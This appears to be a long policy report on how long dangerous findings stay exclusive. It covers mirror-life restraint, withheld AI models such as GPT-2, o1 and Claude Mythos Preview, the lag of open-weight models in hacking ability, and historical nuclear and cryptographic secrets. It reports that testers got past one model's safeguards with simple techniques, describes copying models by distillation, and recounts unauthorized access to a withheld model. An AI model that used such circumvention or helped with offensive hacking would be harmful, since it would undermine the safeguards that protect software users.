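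Someone with a dangerous design still needs the DNA, so screening DNA orders can help even after the design is no longer secret. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, signed an open letter asking American lawmakers to make screening compulsory. From July 2027, researchers with NIH funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a national screening policy, and from October 2027 the same will apply to machines that make DNA in the laboratory. Biosecurity experts worry more about other customers than about the federally funded scientists these rules cover.

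## Can research on mirror life be stopped before it succeeds?

Scientists are trying to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of life's molecules, at least a decade before anyone is likely to manage it. By contrast, when biologists paused work on recombinant DNA and bird flu, some laboratories could already do the experiments. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues), published in *Science* in December 2024, argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Two years later, there is no public sign of anyone trying.

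### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, with the same atoms joined in the same order. One form will not fit where the other does. Katarzyna Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, compared them to gloves in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, since a left glove doesn't fit a right hand. Chemists call this handedness *chirality*. Living things overwhelmingly use only one form of each molecule. The building blocks of their DNA are right-handed, and those of their proteins are left-handed.

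Chemists can already make some mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines. Enzymes in the body quickly break down natural proteins but not their mirror images, so a mirror drug could last longer, according to the American Society for Microbiology's *Mirror Bacteria*. A drug molecule can't reproduce, so few people worry about it.

A mirror bacterium would be a living cell in which every handed molecule had the opposite form. In isolation it would function and multiply just like the ordinary version. People would have to build one, because evolution changes organisms in small steps and could not reverse all those molecules at once.

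Mirror bacteria would be dangerous because of the same mismatch that makes mirror drugs last. To produce antibodies, the immune system usually has to cut up an invader's proteins and display the pieces. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed their host. They would not need to be adapted to a particular host, so the same bacterium might infect people, animals and plants.

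Outside the body, mirror bacteria would be immune to the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria would have more trouble finding food, because many nutrients are handed too. But some common nutrients have no handedness, and Adamala and her co-authors think there are enough of these for mirror bacteria to grow in many places. They could not rule out that mirror bacteria would spread around the world as an invasive species and kill a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

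Medicine would offer limited protection against mirror bacteria. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that most antibiotics are handed molecules, so they would not fit their targets in these bacteria. Researchers could probably develop new drugs and vaccines for people, but they probably could not treat every threatened wild species.

### What the scientists asked for

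Some of the scientists who signed the warning about mirror life had once hoped to help create it, including Adamala and the biochemist Michael Kay, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. The 38 signatories worked in nine countries, including the United States, China, India and Brazil. They included George Church and Craig Venter, who had spent decades on synthetic life, two Nobel laureates, and 16 members of national academies, according to an article by two of the signatories in Think Global Health. Most had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk.

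The signatories recommended that nobody be allowed to do research aimed at creating a mirror organism, and that funders refuse to pay for it. They included bacteria engineered to survive only in a laboratory, because these might escape their safeguards through evolution or human error, and somebody could fairly easily remove the safeguards once the bacteria existed. The signatories also wanted to stop anyone from making a complete set of mirror genes or mirror proteins, and suggested monitoring sales of some ingredients. They aimed to keep several difficult, expensive steps between permitted research and a living mirror cell.

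They asked for no new restrictions on making individual mirror molecules for research and medicine, and thought most work on building ordinary cells from scratch should continue. They also supported research on how the immune system responds to mirror molecules and on detecting mirror bacteria, provided nobody built the bacteria.

Scientists would give up little by not creating mirror bacteria. The bacteria might be used to make mirror drugs, but chemists have other ways to make these. The flu researchers who paused their work in 2012 gave up more, because they thought their experiments would help prevent a pandemic.

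The signatories say the ability to create mirror life is at least ten years away, and estimates usually range from 10 to 30 years. One signatory, James Smith, told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that getting there has been estimated to cost another $500 million to $1 billion. These figures are guesses about engineering far beyond anything biologists have achieved, so they could easily be too high or too low.

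### From a warning to a rule

Scientists had recognised the danger by 1992, when a group writing in *Science* predicted that mirror organisms would have "built-in immunity to attack from normal life" and advised thinking about this before starting. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that funders later supported such work anyway. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a team that wanted to design and build mirror cells. China's national science foundation and the European Commission also paid for work on mirror biological systems.

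By early 2026 researchers had scaled back or abandoned these projects. The 2024 article was not the only cause, because some of its authors had given up the goal before they wrote it. It did lead other institutions to state a position. During 2025 the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the US National Academies held meetings or talks on the subject. At a conference marking fifty years since Asilomar, participants signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

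Several American funders said they would not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life. Britain's main public research funder, UKRI, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the secretary-general, called for international guardrails "well before mirror life becomes possible".

None of these statements could stop a scientist who had funding from elsewhere. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not immediately declared a moratorium. Fady told Ireland that a promise not to do research leading directly to mirror life seemed "a simple ask".

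The firmest rule so far is the US government's July 2026 funding ban. It was due to take effect in mid-November, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). The ban mentions mirror organisms only in footnotes and does not specifically address mirror genes or proteins. Agencies could use its "substantial risk" test to block earlier steps, but scientists have no list of those steps.

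The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, which was still preparing its recommendations in mid-2026, may produce more detailed proposals. Its chairs include the president of the European Research Council and the head of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shenzhen, though they serve as individuals. In November, RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) still put mirror life 10 to 30 years away and described policy discussions as "emerging".

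### Where should the line go?

The synthetic biologist John Glass, another signatory, said that nearly everyone thinks creating a mirror organism is "a very, very bad idea". The disagreement is over useful research that might bring one closer.

Much of the argument is about the mirror ribosome. A ribosome is the part of a cell that makes proteins, and a mirror version could make large quantities of mirror proteins for medicine without living cells. It would also be an important step towards mirror life. WHO reports that some scientists regard making one as a red line. Others, especially in biomedicine and biotechnology, worry that such limits would hold back new drugs. Fady would prefer that nobody made one, but could accept it if its makers never put it into an organism or synthetic cell.

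British officials favour drawing the line at self-replication. The UK Government's *Mirror life*, a summary of an expert meeting in January 2025, separates individual mirror components from anything that can copy itself, so that rules on self-replication don't obstruct work on components. Scientists can tell which side of this line an experiment is on, which is an advantage. But if researchers may do everything short of self-replication, that last step will take little extra work. The signatories' limit on complete sets of genes and proteins is better suited to preventing that, although it would still allow a mirror ribosome.

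Laboratories are also improving the components while the debate continues. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the UN board as noting that laboratories have already built "several foundational mirror parts". The board warned that further progress could lower the cost of attempting a whole mirror organism and increase the number of people able to try.

### How strong is the evidence of danger?

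Nobody has seen a mirror bacterium, so every prediction about one is an inference. Asimov Press noted that the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the 300-page technical report behind the *Science* article. Kay conceded that there was "a lot of uncertainty" and too little information to estimate the risk definitively, according to IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity*.

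Computer simulations by Fady's think tank suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror life. The claim about immune systems is less well supported. The immune system distinguishes the body's own cells from foreign ones partly by the sugar chains on their surfaces, and these already vary in handedness between species. Immune defences may therefore cope better with reversed molecules than experiments on proteins suggest. Fady wants laboratories to test this, which they could do without advancing efforts to create mirror life.

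Experiments on separate molecules would reduce the uncertainty, but only a living mirror bacterium could show how one would fare in the wild, and by then it might be too late to act on the answer. The signatories therefore want the burden of proof to fall on anyone who proposes to build one. That is reasonable for an organism with few benefits and possibly irreversible harms, but harder to justify for a mirror ribosome, which might lead to useful medicines. The immune experiments therefore matter most for deciding how far restrictions should extend beyond the organism.

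### Did the warning spread the idea?

Craig Gidney complained that Google's announcement drew attention to its quantum attack, and the same complaint could be made about the mirror-life warning. Before December 2024, mirror life interested a small group of specialists. Since then, popular magazines have written about it, and anyone can download the technical report, which covers the feasibility of mirror bacteria as well as their dangers.

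The idea of mirror life had been in print for 32 years, and governments had openly funded work towards it. If the risks had been kept secret, the researchers doing that work would have continued in good faith. The essay *Biological risk from the mirror world* argues that people can avoid the threat "only if we have common knowledge of it".

Unlike Google, the signatories could not reveal that a solution existed, because nobody has made a mirror cell. By publishing the warning, they may have told a hostile government that the organism could be a terrible weapon. But this weapon would take many years and perhaps a billion dollars to develop, and it might kill the attacker's own people and crops. On balance, the warning probably reduced the risk, since the people closest to building a mirror bacterium were scientists who could be persuaded not to.

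### Why restraint has held, and how it could fail

Two years without a mirror bacterium is weak evidence that the campaign works, because nobody could have built one in that time anyway. The scientists who dropped the goal and the funders who refused to support it are better evidence, but they had little to lose. No company was close to selling a product that needed mirror bacteria, and no laboratory had a nearly finished result that a rival might publish first, as Frédéric Joliot's team feared in 1939.

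The size of the project also makes it easier to stop. The American grant of 2019 was less than 1 percent of the lowest cost estimate, so a serious attempt would need far more money and would be hard to run from one small laboratory. A few large funders can therefore block most open attempts. The early agreement also includes scientists in the United States, China and Europe, where the earlier funding came from.

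This could change as the work gets cheaper. If mirror drugs succeed, companies will want better ways to make mirror proteins, and some may object to limits that seemed harmless in 2024. A government could also start a secret programme, and outsiders might not learn of it until the organism existed.

If scientists created a living mirror cell, the restraint would clearly have failed, even if the cell never left the laboratory. Kay thinks that would be "incredibly difficult" to reverse. But it would make sense to count the restraint as failing much earlier, for example if a major funder paid for work aimed at creating a mirror cell, or if a laboratory made a complete set of mirror genes. A new mirror protein for a medicine would not count, since the signatories never asked anyone to stop making those.

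Someone has to watch for the earlier signs. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that scientists and officials often think at first that self-regulation may be enough. After RAND took them through scenarios in which self-regulation failed, many of the experts concluded that existing controls were insufficient. Many also felt it was too early to act, and Zakaria asked what would show that the time had come and whose job it would be to notice.

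## How long have withheld AI capabilities stayed exclusive?

Unlike mirror cells, which nobody has built yet, restricted AI models already exist, and rival companies are often only months behind. OpenAI first withheld a language model in 2019, citing its dangers. In that case and the best-documented ones since, anyone could download a model of roughly similar ability four to just over six months after the announcement. Rival companies sometimes caught up within weeks.

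### Method, weights and access

A developer can withhold a model's training method, meaning the data, the algorithms and the many practical choices involved. It can withhold the model's weights, so that nobody else can run the model on their own computers or remove its restrictions. It can also withhold access, by not letting people send the model requests. Most leading American companies sell access but keep the weights and much of the method secret.

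A company can close a user's account if it regrets giving them access, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded or make a former employee forget a method.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it, often convincingly. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It described the method in a paper and released a small version, but withheld the training data, the training code and the largest version, which had 1.5 billion weights.

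OpenAI called this a staged release. It published a larger version in May, one about half the full size on 20 August, and the full model on 5 November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then it had withheld the full weights for almost nine months.

Outsiders built their own versions of GPT-2 before OpenAI released the full-size model. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced a copy, which turned out to be weaker than the original, but decided not to release it after talking to OpenAI and others. On 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, published their version, six months and eight days after OpenAI's announcement. They had to collect their own web pages to train it on, and estimated that the computing would cost about $50,000. OpenAI's paper had already described the model, so withholding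 the weights kept GPT-2 only from people who lacked the money or patience to train a copy.

### o1 and R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. This time OpenAI sold access to the model but withheld the method. It disclosed that it had used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, and that o1 did better with more training and more time to think. It did not publish the algorithm or the data, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. One reason OpenAI gave for hiding the reasoning was competitive advantage, so o1 was closer to a trade secret than to a dangerous finding, but it is still a good test of how long a training method can stay exclusive.

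The Chinese company DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model online on 20 November, about ten weeks after the o1 preview. On 20 January 2025, four months and eight days after the o1 preview, it published the weights of the finished model, R1, with a paper explaining how it had made the model. R1 scored 79.8 percent on a 2024 American school mathematics competition, and o1 scored 79.2. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a January 2025 analysis which found that R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

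DeepSeek's method was simple. The model attempts each problem several times, and a program checks the final answers. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25, so the right attempts are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below it. Training then makes the model more likely to write attempts like the right ones and less likely to write attempts like the wrong ones, in proportion to those differences. An experimental version trained this way, with no human examples of reasoning, improved from 15.6 percent to 71 percent on the same competition.

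Outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek reached the same ability by OpenAI's method or a different one, because OpenAI has not published its method. But OpenAI had revealed the most useful fact on the first day, which was that large-scale reinforcement learning produces a model that reasons well.

The four-month figure also leaves out the time before OpenAI announced o1. Reuters reported in November 2023 that the company had a promising reasoning project called Q*, which later became o1. If so, OpenAI was at least fourteen months ahead of R1, and most of that lead came before the announcement. Google similarly kept its quantum attack quiet for about nine months, and its lead lasted two months after the announcement.

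### Copying a model through its answers

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had used *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek later denied doing this deliberately for R1, but acknowledged that the web pages it trained on included text written by OpenAI's models.

To distil a model, a developer might send it 100,000 mathematics problems and save the worked solutions. The developer then discards solutions with wrong answers and trains a second model to predict each remaining solution word by word. The second model learns to solve many of the same problems, though its weights differ from the first model's. The developer doesn't need to steal those weights, because an ordinary customer account may be enough to collect the solutions.

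Distillation works well because a model can learn from a good solution much more easily than it can find one. In DeepSeek's own tests, a smaller model trained by trial and error solved 47 percent of a set of competition problems. The same starting model solved 72.6 percent when DeepSeek instead trained it on examples produced mostly by R1.

But a rival can copy only the output it can see. By hiding o1's reasoning, OpenAI withheld the part that a rival would most have wanted to copy. Filters that block dangerous requests have a similar effect. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) examined Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Given 41 known flaws in a browser component, the leading models took control of the target program in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that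 Moonshot might have distilled general skills from Anthropic's Claude models but not advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block such answers. The result fits this explanation but doesn't prove that Moonshot copied Claude, since a model trained mainly on ordinary programming might get the same scores.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it could surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks. Its hacking skills came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously, abilities that other AI companies were also trying to improve.

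Anthropic gave the model to defenders so they could fix software before attackers had anything similar. The eleven outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access too. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of free use and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software.

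The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It found another, 16 years old, in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic described only flaws that already had a fix. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the details, so that it could later prove what it knew in April without revealing it then.

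About 99 percent of the flaws had no fix at the time of the announcement, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. By 22 May Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said checking and repairing them now took longer than finding them. Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was extending access to about 150 more organisations.

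Anthropic had trouble keeping even the model's existence secret. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* describes how a misconfigured publishing system exposed a draft of the announcement. On the day of the launch, a few members of a private online chat group reportedly gained access to the model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, relays Bloomberg's account that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location using information that hackers had earlier taken from the AI training company Mercor. Two weeks later, the group still had access.

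The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and reportedly did not use the model for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity extended beyond a supplier's systems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). David Lindner, a security executive, said thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made such a leak almost inevitable. He also concluded that China must already have breached the model. No public evidence supports that, and this incident is weak evidence for it, because the group gained access that Anthropic could cut off, and nobody has reported that it copied the weights.

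### When did rivals catch up?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before and after release. One test is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

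On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the same attack in 2 of 10 attempts. On separate expert-level puzzles, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 percent of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. According to The Decoder, AISI thought such skills were increasingly a by-product of general improvements in AI.

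These differences are too small to rank the two models. One extra success in ten attempts could easily be luck. AISI had also reported 73 percent for Mythos Preview on expert puzzles a few weeks earlier, so its two scores for that model differed more than the two models' scores did.

Mythos Preview also improved. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version finished the company attack in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It also finished a second simulation, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explained that several early comparisons had used an internal version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one the partners received, so GPT-5.5 had matched a version that was already out of date.

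Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The partners' version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5 months.

Anthropic's clear lead over OpenAI probably ended in June, eleven weeks after the launch of Mythos Preview. That month, an improved version of OpenAI's security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, beat Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos 5 on important tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The two companies had been developing similar abilities at the same time. OpenAI could hardly have trained GPT-5.5 from scratch in the 23 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the publication of AISI's results, so the announcement can't explain most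 of OpenAI's progress.

### Danger as marketing

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Critics had accused OpenAI of much the same thing over GPT-2. A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell tells customers and investors that the product is powerful, and outsiders without access can't check the claim. But Altman was criticising a competitor, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI also makes organisations register to use its models that are best at hacking.

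Epoch AI's review suggests that Anthropic was partly right about Mythos Preview. The model was much better than earlier ones at turning a known flaw into a working attack, but the evidence that it was better at finding flaws is weaker. Serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations rose to 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May, but Anthropic was paying for an enormous search at the time, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it was better than the AI tools the project already used.

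A company's frightening announcement can be true even if the company profits from it. AISI's tests are useful because AISI is a government body that had access to the model and no commercial interest in it. The tests support Anthropic's claim that the model could attack weakly defended networks, but not the idea that only Anthropic could build such a model.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

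While OpenAI and Anthropic controlled access to their best hacking models, attackers without accounts had to wait for an open-weight model. The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had trained it by letting it practise hacking in controlled environments. Mythos Preview had never been on general sale, so GLM-5.3 more likely gained this skill through practice than through distillation from that model.

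Z.ai thought GLM-5.3 was so capable that it withheld the weights for two weeks while it tested safeguards and gave selected security partners access. It then released the weights for anyone to use, less than five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote for Anthropic that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but Epoch AI's scores give Anthropic's comparison some support. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the hacking index, slightly below Mythos Preview's 165.

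Researchers measure the lag between closed and open-weight models by giving an open-weight model a set of tests, finding the earlier closed model that scored about the same, and counting the months between them. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI estimated it at 6 to 7 months.

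| Open-weight model | Closed model it resembled | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI's short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI's company attack | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI's short tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Between GPT-5.4 (March 2026) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Epoch AI's index | 6 to 7 months, counted from October |
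| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | AISI's newer simulated attacks | 4½ months |

The two organisations disagree less than their estimates suggest, because they count from different dates. AISI counts from the release of the open-weight model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for Epoch AI, compares GLM-5.3 with where the closed models were 6 to 7 months earlier, which fits the dates only if the count starts in October. Counting from the release of GLM-5.3 in August gives 4 to 5 months. AISI's method measures how long open-weight models took to catch up, while Epoch AI's measures how old the best freely available ability is now. Epoch AI's figure therefore grows every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

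The measured lag also depends on the test. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on short tasks, but in the company attack it did worse than a model released seven months earlier that was not the best of its time. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put GLM-5.2 four months behind on hacking and six months behind overall. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months across all kinds of tasks since January 2026.

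When a test becomes too easy, several models score near the maximum, which makes the lag look shorter than it is. GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on the CyberGym test with 84.5 percent, but Epoch AI considers that test nearly saturated. AISI's setup probably makes the lag look slightly longer than it is, because its researchers did not tune the open-weight models for their best performance.

The start date is also doubtful, because researchers count from a closed model's release, but its developer had it earlier. Anthropic's partners also had Mythos Preview before its release. The end date can be too early, because some companies offer access to an open-weight model weeks before they publish its weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October but published the weights only in November, so anyone who wanted to run it privately waited longer than the 4½ months in the table.

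That comparison matters most of the five because it shows what happened after the jump of spring 2026. AISI had warned in July that whether open-weight models would keep up with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could not be predicted from earlier lags. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had "broadly held".

*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kimi completed 3 of 10 attempts to attack a small company network with up-to-date antivirus software, while Mythos 5 completed 2. In a harder version, where the attacker started outside the network, Kimi succeeded once in ten attempts and Mythos 5 never did, though their average performance was similar. A successful run cost about $42. With so few attempts, AISI could not rule out modest differences between the models. Nobody was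 defending the networks, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

An open-weight model can be useful to attackers without matching the best closed one, as Epoch AI showed by using GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox. The attacks cost roughly $1,000 each and started from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

### Restrictions and pauses in autumn 2026

By autumn, companies were mostly restricting models for shorter periods or for fewer uses. On 6 October, Anthropic replaced its list of chosen partners with three tiers of access that security professionals can apply for, each with looser filters than the public gets. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and released it publicly 13 days later.

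Z.ai argued against any lasting restrictions. It said that small security teams and volunteer developers should have advanced defensive tools too, not just the customers of a few closed companies, Baptista and Chen reported. Its two-week delay gave its partners only a small fraction of the time Anthropic's partners had to prepare.

Moonshot said it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's capacity for cyberattacks before releasing it, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The model matched Mythos 5 in December and did not refuse any of AISI's tasks. Either Moonshot's changes had little effect or the model had been even better at hacking before them.

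Two American companies also held back models for reasons that went beyond hacking. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in safety tests, but OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Like a moratorium in biology, a training delay postpones a capability instead of hiding it, but one company's delay may not postpone it for long. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days.

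Closed models have meanwhile improved. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported on 2 December that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten AISI's hardest hacking simulation. The simulation's builders had not deliberately left a way in, and a security review had found none. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 failed in all 12 of their attempts. AISI expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed models during 2027.

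## What usually ends secrecy, and how long does it last?

Other developers have usually matched a restricted AI model within months. IBM had found an attack on ciphers by 1974, but academics didn't publish it until 16 years later. The table compares these cases with the others. Where the dates allow, each interval starts when the holders first had the finding. For AI models, it starts at the public announcement, and rediscovery means building an equivalent. The table omits the moratoria and mirror life because nobody had a result to hide.

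| Finding | Who withheld it | Time to rival | Time to rediscovery | Time to public | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of a neutron chain reaction (1933) | Szilard, British Admiralty | About 1 year (Soviet Union); 5½ years (Germany) | About 1 year | 5½ years | Rediscovery |
| Fission releases neutrons (March 1939) | Columbia physicists | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | Rediscovery |
| Carbon absorbs few neutrons (April 1940) | Fermi and Anderson | Not during the war (Germany) | Under 1 year (Soviet Union) | Under 1 year, in a little-noticed Soviet paper | Rediscovery, then release |
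| Plutonium route to a bomb (May 1940) | Turner, then the US government | 2 months (Germany); 2 years 10 months (Soviet Union) | 2 months | 5 years 3 months | Rediscovery, spying, then release |
| A uranium bomb is feasible (July 1941) | British government | 2 months (Soviet Union) | Unclear | 4 years 1 month | Spying, then use of the bomb |
| Implosion (mid-1944) | US government | 3 to 9 months (Soviet Union) | Under 2 years | About 7 years | Spying, then release |
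| Teller–Ulam design (spring 1951) | US government | Under 3 years (Soviet Union) | Under 3 years, probably | 28 years | Rediscovery, then a magazine article |
| Public-key cryptography is possible (January 1970) | GCHQ | Unknown | Nearly 5 years | 6 years 5 months | Rediscovery |
| Cocks's method (November 1973) | GCHQ | Unknown | 3 years 4 months | 3 years 4 months | Rediscovery |
| Differential cryptanalysis (1974) | IBM and the NSA | Unknown | 14 years | 16 years | Rediscovery |
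| Kaminsky's DNS attack (early 2008) | Software makers | About 6 months | About 6 months | About 6 months | Inference, then an accidental leak |
| Spectre and Meltdown (June 2017) | Chip and software makers | None known | Months | 7 months | Inference |
| PHP flaw (August 2026) | PHP developers | 67 days, probably | Same day | 10 weeks | Leak |
| Quantum attack circuits (mid-2025) | Google | None known | About 1 year | About 1 year | Rediscovery |
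| Airborne H5N1 details (December 2011) | Authors and journals, at US request | None known | Months | 4½ to 6 months | Release |
| Botulinum toxin sequence (October 2013) | California health department | None known | None known | 14 months | Release |
| AI-redesigned toxins (2023) | Microsoft's team | None known | None known | About 2 years | Release |
| Full GPT-2 model (February 2019) | OpenAI | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months (copy); 9 months (original) | Rediscovery |
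| o1's training method (September 2024) | OpenAI | 10 weeks | 4 months | 4 months | Rediscovery |
| Mythos Preview's hacking ability (April 2026) | Anthropic | 3 to 11 weeks (OpenAI) | 3 to 11 weeks | Under 5 months | Rediscovery |

### What ended these secrets

Rediscovery was the first thing to end secrecy in 12 of the 20 cases. Spying or leaks came first in three, deliberate release in three and inference in two. A different choice of cases would change these numbers, and some secrets got out in more than one way. For example, German physicists worked out the plutonium route, Soviet spies stole it, and the US government eventually published it.

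Rediscovery usually ended secrecy in cryptography because outsiders could catch up without a factory or a laboratory, and because the agencies had told few people who might leak. The same was true in AI, where several companies were building similar systems at once and each advertised what its models could do.

Spying mattered most for the atomic bomb. In 1944 Igor Kurchatov had about 3,000 pages of recent Soviet intelligence to review, and another Soviet source later put the total at 10,000, according to Ord. One unidentified physicist, code-named Perseus, supplied 237 summaries of secret papers in the spring of 1943. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, handed over documents and samples of purified uranium. Soviet recruiters rarely offered scientists money because they found that appeals to the good of the world worked better.

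Few other governments tried as hard to steal nuclear secrets. German and Japanese spies seem to have learned little about the American project. The United States and Britain hardly spied on the German project until after D-Day, although fear of a German bomb was a main reason they built their own. How long a nuclear secret lasted depended heavily on which rival was trying to get it.

Inference was more damaging in software than in physics because developers have to publish a fix to protect users, and attackers can use the fix to find the flaw.

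Biologists mostly ended their own secrecy. They wanted to publish, no known rival was racing to get the details, and their reasons for waiting could stop applying, for example once DNA companies had updated their screening software. Governments tended to release nuclear secrets, such as implosion, only after a rival had them.

### Testing two estimates

The Defense Science Board's 1970 task force guessed that secrecy lasts five years on average, but its summary was more pessimistic, calling five years unlikely and one year a more reasonable assumption. The task force proposed declassifying most technical information after one to five years, at a time when much top-secret material took twelve years to be declassified.

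The task force's main examples were nuclear, and its estimate fits the nuclear rows of the table well. Except for the carbon figure, each nuclear secret in the table was known to at least one rival within three years, and often within one. The task force also suspected that classification sometimes hides information from friends better than from enemies. Withholding the carbon figure partly illustrates this, because it left Britain relying on its own faulty measurement.

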